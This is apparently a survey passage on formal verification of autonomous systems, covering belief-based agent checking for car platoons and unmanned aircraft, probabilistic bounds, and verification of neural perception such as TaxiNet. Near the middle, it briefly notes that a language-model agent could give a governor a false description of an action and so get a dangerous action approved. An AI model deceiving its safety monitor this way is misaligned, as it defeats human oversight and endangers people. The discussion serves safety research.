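The theorem depends on requirements that keep belief and timing separate. A requirement can specify that a manoeuvre finishes within five seconds and that the agent believes the manoeuvre has started, but not that the agent comes to believe something within five seconds. The method therefore cannot express how quickly an agent must update its beliefs after an event, which may be what matters most when there is an obstacle on a motorway.

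The verified program also had no procedures for communication delays, which should keep a platoon safe during a short delay and dissolve it if the delay persists. With these procedures included, AJPF could not verify any requirement. Kamali, Linker and Fisher later added reasoning about space in *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018). They distinguished the stretch of road a vehicle needs to operate safely from the stretch it merely claims before changing lane.

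### Aircraft and the Rules of the Air

Pilots must follow the Rules of the Air, so part of the specification for an unmanned aircraft already exists. In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues (2011) chose three of the British rules. An aircraft must turn right if another approaches head-on and there is danger of collision. It must turn only left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise. It must not taxi without permission.

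They started with a simple model in SPIN, a standard model checker, and it satisfied all three rules. They then wrote a Gwendolen agent with 44 plans and verified it against the same rules with AJPF. In the SPIN model, the rule about head-on aircraft is

$$\Box(\textit{object approaching} \to \textit{direction} = \textit{right}).$$

The condition on the left refers to an alert from a sensor unit, which in the model raises alerts arbitrarily. The proof therefore covers how the aircraft responds to an alert, whether or not another aircraft is present.

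The rules about turning right and turning left conflict when an aircraft approaches head-on near an aerodrome. Webster and colleagues prioritised avoiding the collision by adding an exception to the left-turn formula. A pilot would surely do the same, but a person had to make that decision before the checker could run. The complete rules contain about 15,000 words, and *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) describes formalising them all as impractical. Some passages allow several interpretations, and others depend on good judgement, since turning right is wrong if it leads to a worse danger.

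In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues (2014) extended the work to 23 properties, some based on interviews with experts about good airmanship. They found that one requirement was false for a version of the program, traced the error, corrected it and verified the requirement again.

Webster and colleagues also verified one property that concerns where the aircraft are rather than what the program believes. A rule that aircraft must stay at least 500 feet apart involves distance and time, so arbitrary alerts are not enough to check it. They built a more explicit model of the airspace and verified that their aircraft always keeps this distance from an intruder. The result holds only if real aircraft and sensors behave as the model assumes, and they proposed using flight simulations to test and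 refine the model.

### Is it enough to decide correctly?

The results on obstacles, platoons and head-on aircraft all show that the agent decides correctly given its beliefs. Dennis and colleagues argue that this is the right thing to prove. They say that nobody can guarantee that a machine will achieve something in the real world, and that trying to model the world hides assumptions in code that users will never read. Their approach states the assumptions in the theorem, where a regulator can dispute them. They also consider it crucial that an agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe.

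The division also suits aviation. Regulators already certify airframes and flight control systems, and they examine pilots separately. Webster and colleagues therefore concentrate on the software that makes decisions in the pilot's place. A pilot who follows the rules on the basis of a faulty instrument has not made a bad decision, even if it leads to an accident. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) calls this kind of analysis "necessary, though not sufficient", and Webster and colleagues offered it as only one piece of evidence.

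Critics object to separating an agent's decisions from the uncertainty of the data they are based on. *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (2016) instead models an unmanned aircraft as a whole, using probabilities from small simulations, and calculates how likely various outcomes are. *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (2016) restricts the agent's language so that its decisions form a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. The proof assumes that sensory events are independent, which is doubtful for a real vehicle because fog can obscure the view of all its cameras at once.

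Dennis and colleagues accept much of this. They would like to start from the reliability of the sensors and actions, say 98% for each, and derive how often the agent avoids believing that it is in a bad state, say 97% of the time. But this result would still be about beliefs, and an agent can avoid believing that it is in a bad state by failing to detect it.

That seems the more serious weakness, because an agent's decisions affect what it will believe. Webster and colleagues' aircraft queries its subsystems one at a time, including the sensor that detects other aircraft. If it queried that sensor too rarely, it could miss other aircraft and still respond correctly to every alert it received. The designer can require the agent to keep querying the sensor, and AJPF can check this requirement because querying is an action. However, the method doesn't prompt the designer to add it.

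The list of possible inputs is another weak point, since a person compiles it by hand. Dennis and colleagues often had to shorten it to keep the number of states manageable, and they excluded corrupted messages and unknown senders from the satellite study. An agent may decide badly on an input that is not on the list.

### Arguing that the beliefs are true

To show that a correct decision leads to a safe outcome, one must separately show that the relevant beliefs are true, usually by testing. The satellite team moved its test satellites off course by hand to see whether the whole system recovered, and the platoon team tested its platoon in a racing simulator and with outdoor rovers. Such tests cover the sensors and controllers that AJPF leaves out, but only in the situations tested.

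Another way is to monitor the assumptions while the machine runs. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues proposed that a system use models of itself and of safety to decide whether it can keep going. Monitoring works only for assumptions whose failure can be observed. A monitor can never observe the failure of "the satellite eventually believes it is in position", because the satellite may still form that belief later, so the assumption needs a deadline. A monitor that reads the same faulty sensor as the agent will also miss the fault.

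A separate proof can replace some of this testing. One such proof, done with KeYmaera, covers the distance between cars, assuming correct measurements of position and speed. Proving that the measurements are correct is harder, especially if a neural network interprets the camera image.

The platoon and aircraft studies date from 2011 to 2018, and since 2025 much of the new work has been on agents built on large language models. Such an agent usually has no fixed list of plans and no database of beliefs that AJPF could inspect, and its possible inputs are practically unlimited. Some companies test these agents in simulated environments, which can reveal failures but proves nothing about untried cases. Designers also use *governors*, simpler programs that can veto an agent's actions and are easier to verify. The idea goes back at least to 2009. A designer could prove that a governor never approves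 an action it believes to be dangerous. But if the governor relies on the language model's description of the action, a false description can still get a dangerous action approved.

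## Do the guarantees hold with noisy sensors and learned perception?

The proof that a derived machine's state is always true assumes that its inputs are true. In the four-cell world, a sensor reading of 1 means the robot is in cell 0. If glare makes the sensor read 1 while the robot is in cell 3, the register holds 1 at the next tick and 2 at the one after, and both bounds are false. The register returns to 3 on the third tick if the sensor has gone back to reading 0. A false reading of 0 is harmless here, because it can only leave the bound unchanged or loosen it.

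If glare can occur in any cell, then by the definition of knowledge the machine learns nothing about the robot's location from a reading of 1, even if glare occurs in only one run in a million. Rosenschein and Kaelbling pointed out that the rule for combining components no longer holds under the obvious weaker definition, in which a signal carries the information that $p$ if it makes $p$ very probable.

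### Two signals that cancel out

A small example shows how badly the rule can fail. Let $p$ be "the doorway is clear", and suppose there are 19 equally likely states:

| States | Doorway clear? | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | yes | on | off |
| 10 to 18 | yes | off | on |
| 19 | no | on | on |

Signal A is on in ten states, and the doorway is clear in nine of them, so $p$ has probability 0.9 given only that A is on. The same is true of B. But both signals are on only in state 19, where the doorway is blocked, so $p$ has probability 0 given that both are on. If an engineer tries to be cautious by letting the robot drive only when both signals are on, the robot will drive only when the doorway is blocked.

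This cannot happen when the guarantees are certain, because learning that B is on only removes states. Removing states cannot create an exception, but it can change the proportion of exceptions.

The example is extreme, since the two signals are wrong together and never right together. Ordinary sensors cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose the doorway is clear half the time, and each sensor is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. After one reading of "clear", the probability that the doorway is clear is 0.9. If a second sensor agrees, the probability rises to about 0.99, but if it disagrees, the probability falls to 0.5. If a third sensor then also reads "blocked", it falls to 0.1.

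### Bounds that survive new information

Rosenschein and Michal Irani tried to restore composition with what they called stable probabilities. The designer states bounds on the probability of a proposition given part of the machine's state. Their Prolog prototype derived circuits from such statements one component at a time, much as Ruler derives them from facts.

Rosenschein and Kaelbling summarise the method without a formal definition of "stable". On the natural reading, a bound $\beta$ for location $a$ with value $v$ is stable if

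$$P(p \mid s) \geq \beta \quad\text{for every complete machine state } s \text{ in which } a \text{ has the value } v.$$

The bound then holds given any further facts about the machine's state, because the probability of $p$ given those facts is a weighted average of numbers that are all at least $\beta$. Suppose a second location has a stable bound $\gamma$ for another proposition $q$. Then $p$ fails with probability at most $1-\beta$ and $q$ with probability at most $1-\gamma$, so both hold with probability at least $\beta+\gamma-1$. When both bounds are 1, this is the old rule that the pair carries the information that $p$ and $q$. Each added proposition with a bound below 1 weakens the guarantee, so the conjunction of ten propositions with bounds of 0.99 has a bound of only 0.9.

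Stable bounds can be much lower than the figures an engineer would measure for one sensor. In the 19-state example, the only stable lower bound for signal A is 0. "Clear" has a stable bound of 0.5 in a machine with two of the ordinary sensors and 0.1 in a machine with three. So whoever adds a sensor has to recheck the bounds on the old ones, which was never necessary when the guarantees were certain.

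### Learning the program instead

The same project, which ran from 1989 to 1990, also investigated whether the agent could do part of the programmer's work by learning from trial and error. In Rosenschein and Kaelbling's ideal, the programmer specifies the world and the intended behaviour, a compiler turns the specification into efficient code, and the agent fills in details and corrects the specification's errors from experience.

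Kaelbling's 1990 doctoral thesis studied *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent receives a signal after each action of how well things went and adjusts its choices accordingly. Some of her algorithms learned only Boolean functions that are an "or" of conditions, each combining at most $k$ inputs with "and". This restriction makes learning easier, and the result is still a small circuit. The work ended with a demonstration on a small mobile robot.

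A learned circuit can correct a designer's mistaken assumption, which a derived circuit can't do, but it comes without a derivation. A reward shows that an action turned out well, but it doesn't show that a particular proposition is true whenever a certain wire is live. Anyone who wants a guarantee has to examine the machine after training, as most later work on neural networks does.

### Putting the network into the model

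*Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) extends the models that checkers such as MCMAS use. Each agent's local state consists of a private state and a *percept*. At every step the agents choose actions by ordinary rules, and the environment and the private states change. A neural network then computes each agent's new percept from the new state of the environment. The environment's states consist of real numbers, so a checker cannot list them all.

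Instead, they translate the whole question into a *mixed-integer linear program*, a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. This works because the networks use the function $y=\max(0,x)$ at each node, which consists of two straight pieces. One standard translation is

$$y \geq x,\qquad y \geq 0,\qquad y \leq x + M(1-\delta),\qquad y \leq M\delta,\qquad \delta\in\{0,1\},$$

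where $M$ is a number larger than $x$ can ever be, in either direction. If $\delta=1$, the inequalities force $y=x$, and if $\delta=0$, they force $y=0$. Each node therefore adds one yes-or-no choice. The translation makes a fresh copy of the variables for every step and every combination of actions that matters. A solver then looks for an initial state that violates the requirement. If there is none, the requirement holds.

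Their test involves two aircraft on a near-collision course. Each has a warning system that issues one of nine advisories every second, and its pilot responds by choosing between two accelerations. The system contains nine networks, one for each previous advisory, and each network has seven hidden layers of 45 nodes. The question is whether one pilot has a strategy that puts the aircraft more than 100 feet apart vertically after $k$ seconds. These are the times in seconds for the version that builds one large program:

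| Steps | Other aircraft 30 ft below | 10 ft above | 50 ft above | 90 ft above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 303 | 994 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 4 | over an hour | over an hour | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 5 | over an hour | over an hour | 9.6 | 9.2 |

The aircraft start 25 seconds from losing their horizontal separation, so even the longest check covers only a fifth of the encounter. Removing the limit on the number of steps would make the problem undecidable.

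The result concerns only behaviour, because the logic has operators for what a group of agents can bring about but none for what they know. It also allows strategies that are not uniform, so a pilot may appear to have a strategy that depends on facts the pilot can't observe, as Bob did with the safe. Akintunde and colleagues did not define a knowledge operator, though their model would support one in which an agent knows whatever holds in every reachable state where it has the same private state and percept.

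The example has no sensor noise either. The networks receive the exact relative altitude and climb rates, so the result does not depend on how well a data set represents the world. But the result does not cover an aircraft whose altimeter is wrong unless the designer adds the possible errors to the environment and runs the check again.

Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell (2024), in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, extended this approach to systems with any number of agents by reducing the problem to one with a bounded number, and tried it on a guarding game. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023) adds probabilities. In its example, a vehicle gets information about a pedestrian only from a neural classifier that predicts the pedestrian's intention, while its opponent sees the full state, including the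 vehicle's percept.

### Networks that remember

A network that reads only the current state cannot detect that an earlier reading was odd. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) verified agents with *recurrent* networks. These networks pass a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next.

They first try a fast method that tracks only a lower and an upper bound for each variable. Their own example shows what it loses. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be inputs between 0 and 1, and let

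$$y_1=\max(0,\,x_2-x_1),\qquad y_2=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad z_t=\max(0,\,y_1-y_2+z_{t-1}),\qquad z_0=0.$$

Taken separately, $y_1$ lies between 0 and 1 and $y_2$ between 0 and 2, so $y_1-y_2$ might be as large as 1, and the upper bound on $z$ grows by 1 at every step. But $y_1$ and $y_2$ depend on the same inputs. Their difference is $-2x_1$ if $x_2\geq x_1$ and $-(x_1+x_2)$ otherwise. It is never positive, so $z$ is always 0. The bounds are true but much too loose because, as with the bound in the four-cell register, the chosen form cannot express the missing fact. When the bounds don't settle the question, Hosseini and colleagues solve exact mixed-integer programs, using the bounds to eliminate some of the yes-or-no choices.

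For requirements without a time limit, they look for an *inductive invariant*, a set of states that contains every initial state and from which no step leads out. If every state in the set is safe, the system stays safe forever. Rosenschein's proof has the same form, but he built his machine so that the invariant would hold. Here an algorithm has to find an invariant for a network that nobody designed with a proof in mind. The search may fail, because the problem is undecidable in general.

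Hosseini and colleagues proved that a network with two recurrent layers of 16 nodes, controlling a cart that balances a pole, keeps the pole within each of four angle limits indefinitely. Each check took at most 12 seconds. For a network with a single layer of 32 nodes, two of the four checks reached the time limit of 10,000 seconds. For a lunar lander controlled by a network with two layers of 32 nodes, they checked ten steps in about seven to nine minutes, compared with 23 to 37 minutes for the best earlier method. In a game with two or four agents, the checking time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps, and they stopped at nine steps.

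All these requirements are about the environment. Hosseini and colleagues write that they are not interested in the agents' hidden states, though the logic could easily include them. An inequality about a hidden state would be easy to add, but it would not express what the agent knows. To determine that, the checker must compare all the points where the agent's hidden state is the same. With exact real numbers, this would probably credit the agent with too much knowledge. Two histories may lead to hidden states that differ only in the twentieth decimal place. By this definition, the agent could tell the histories apart, although the difference might never affect what it does.

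The proofs also concern simplified environments. Hosseini and colleagues replaced the trigonometric functions in the real equations for the pole and the lander with piecewise-linear approximations.

### Replacing a camera by a table of errors

Exact methods are impractical for an agent that sees through a camera, because its neural networks are large and no formula describes which images the camera will produce at a given place. Many researchers therefore check whether a network is *robust*, meaning that small changes to its input do not change its output. For example, *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) checks networks whose outputs feed a system for probabilistic logical reasoning. But a robust network may still give the same wrong answer for a range of similar images.

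Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, left the network out of the model. They studied an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along a taxiway. Its 24-layer network, TaxiNet, takes a 360-by-200-pixel image and estimates the plane's heading and its distance from the centre line. A controller then decides whether to go straight or turn.

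They divided positions into five ranges and headings into three, and ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images. These are the counts for heading:

| Actual heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Each row gives the probabilities for one actual heading. If the plane is heading straight, the model returns "straight" with probability $4{,}748/7{,}035=0.675$, "left" with probability 0.304 and "right" with probability 0.021. These random estimates replace the camera and the network. They form a Markov chain with the controller and a simple model of the plane's movement, and the model checker PRISM computes the probability that the plane leaves the taxiway or turns too far. The size of the network no longer affects the check, which takes less than a tenth of a second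 for 30 steps.

We can work out the first two steps of the chain by hand. A plane on the centre line and heading straight gets a needless command to turn about 39% of the time. In 27% of all cases the turn is to the right, which leaves the plane to the right of the line and heading right. From there, the controller has a nearly 4% chance of turning it right again, and in this coarse model a second right turn exceeds the 35-degree limit. The total risk in the first two decisions is therefore about 1%.

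This result concerns behaviour, and the table also shows how little the estimates guarantee. All three headings sometimes produce the estimate "left", so by the definition of knowledge a controller that receives it knows nothing about the heading. Only 2,010 of the 4,360 images that produced this estimate, or 46%, showed a plane heading left, so the 0.957 in the row for "left" is not the estimate's reliability. Unlike the row probabilities, the 46% depends on how often each heading occurs in the data.

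The estimate "right" doesn't guarantee that the plane isn't heading left. The two never occurred together in the data, but zero cases in 2,101 images are compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 700, at 95% confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues allowed for sampling error by computing confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but they ignored transitions that never occurred in their data, which treats them as impossible. They also couldn't analyse more than four steps within two hours.

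They added a safeguard that works somewhat like Rosenschein's valid bit. A rule uses the values of certain nodes in TaxiNet to predict whether the current estimate is likely to be badly wrong. If so, the system takes another picture, and it aborts after a set number of failures in a row. About 82% of the images pass. The network gets 76% of headings right on these images, against 70% on all images, and the probability of an accident falls. The safeguard is still weaker than a valid bit of 1, which comes with a guarantee, because nearly a quarter of the headings that pass are wrong.

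Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the distribution of images stays the same and that the test images represent it. The Markov chain also assumes that, once we know where the plane is, errors in successive images are independent. The probability that TaxiNet mistakes "straight" for "left" three times in a row is then $0.304^3$, or about 3%. If low sun causes the mistake, the sun will probably still be low in the next image, and the real probability could be close to 30%. The safeguard has the same weakness, because a second image taken in the same fog may be no better than the first.

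### When the light changes

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) reports that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. A model built from an equal mixture of the two, with about 73% accuracy, gives a 2% chance of three wrong headings in a row. In the dark, the chance is almost 10%, even if successive errors are independent.

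Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate table of errors for each condition. A *scenario* is a condition together with a number of steps, such as 20 steps in bright light. They summarise each scenario by a matrix $A$, which gives the probability of moving from each safe state to each other one, and a vector $b$, which gives the probability of an accident from each starting state. Two scenarios in succession have the summary

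$$(A_1,b_1)\,;\,(A_2,b_2) = (A_1A_2,\; b_1+A_1b_2).$$

The second part adds the chance of an accident in the first scenario to the chance of completing the first safely and then having an accident in the second. With a single safe state, a bright stretch with a 1% risk followed by a dark one with a 10% risk gives a total risk of $0.01+0.99\times0.1$, or 10.9%.

A designer often doesn't know the order of the scenarios in advance, so Watson and colleagues also give rules that bound the risk for every order. The simplest argument of this type uses a set of acceptable starting distributions. If every scenario that starts in the set also ends in it, and each has a risk of at most $\varepsilon$, then $n$ scenarios in any order have a total risk of at most $n\varepsilon$. Watson and colleagues applied their method to the taxiing system and to a simulated model racing car, for which the scenarios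 were straight stretches, left turns and right turns.

This partly solves the problem of changing conditions, but an expert still has to list the conditions and supply representative data for each. If the list contains only "bright" and "dark", the bound does not cover a wet taxiway with reflections. The result again concerns the probability of an accident. The verifier's model separates bright scenarios from dark ones, but the controller may be unable to detect which it is in.

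Watson and colleagues contrast their tables with *contracts*, which state what the perception component must deliver for the system to be safe. A contract is close to the declared meaning of an input in situated automata. It supports a proof without probabilities, but does not quantify the risk when perception fails to meet it. The table is therefore more useful for a network that misjudges nearly half of all dark images. In their survey *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) make the general point that proofs apply to the model and not to the actual system. They regard matching the assumptions to the model as the greatest barrier to certification.

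### Bounds on the size of an error

Another kind of statistical guarantee limits how far an estimate can be from the truth. *Conformal prediction* provides one without assuming anything about how the network works. Suppose we run the network on 99 labelled images, rank the errors by size and take the 90th smallest, say 1.5 metres. If a new image comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that it is at most 1.5 metres is at least 0.9.

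A designer could then declare that an estimate of 3 metres from the centre line means "between 1.5 and 4.5 metres", and derive or check the rest of the machine on that basis. But the risk that at least one estimate is outside its limits grows with the number of steps. If we don't assume that the errors are independent, being 95% sure that all the estimates in 30 steps are within their limits requires each to have at most a 1 in 600 chance of falling outside them. Establishing that takes at least 599 images.

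The condition that new images come from the same source is also harder to meet than it looks, because the agent's mistakes affect what it sees next. TaxiNet works best near the centre line, probably because most of its training images came from there. Once a wrong estimate steers the plane away from the line, TaxiNet receives images that are rare in its training data, and its errors grow just when the plane needs to correct its course.

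One remedy is to set different error limits for different states, so that the designer can allow a larger error far from the line. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda on testing and verifying systems with learned components, cites work on conformal bounds of this kind. But the probability that a limit holds is still an average over any conditions the designer has not separated. If four fifths of the images are bright, a limit that always holds for bright images and fails for half of the dark ones still holds for 90% of all images. Like the 0.9 from signal A, that figure stops applying once the machine has a second sensor that detects the dark.
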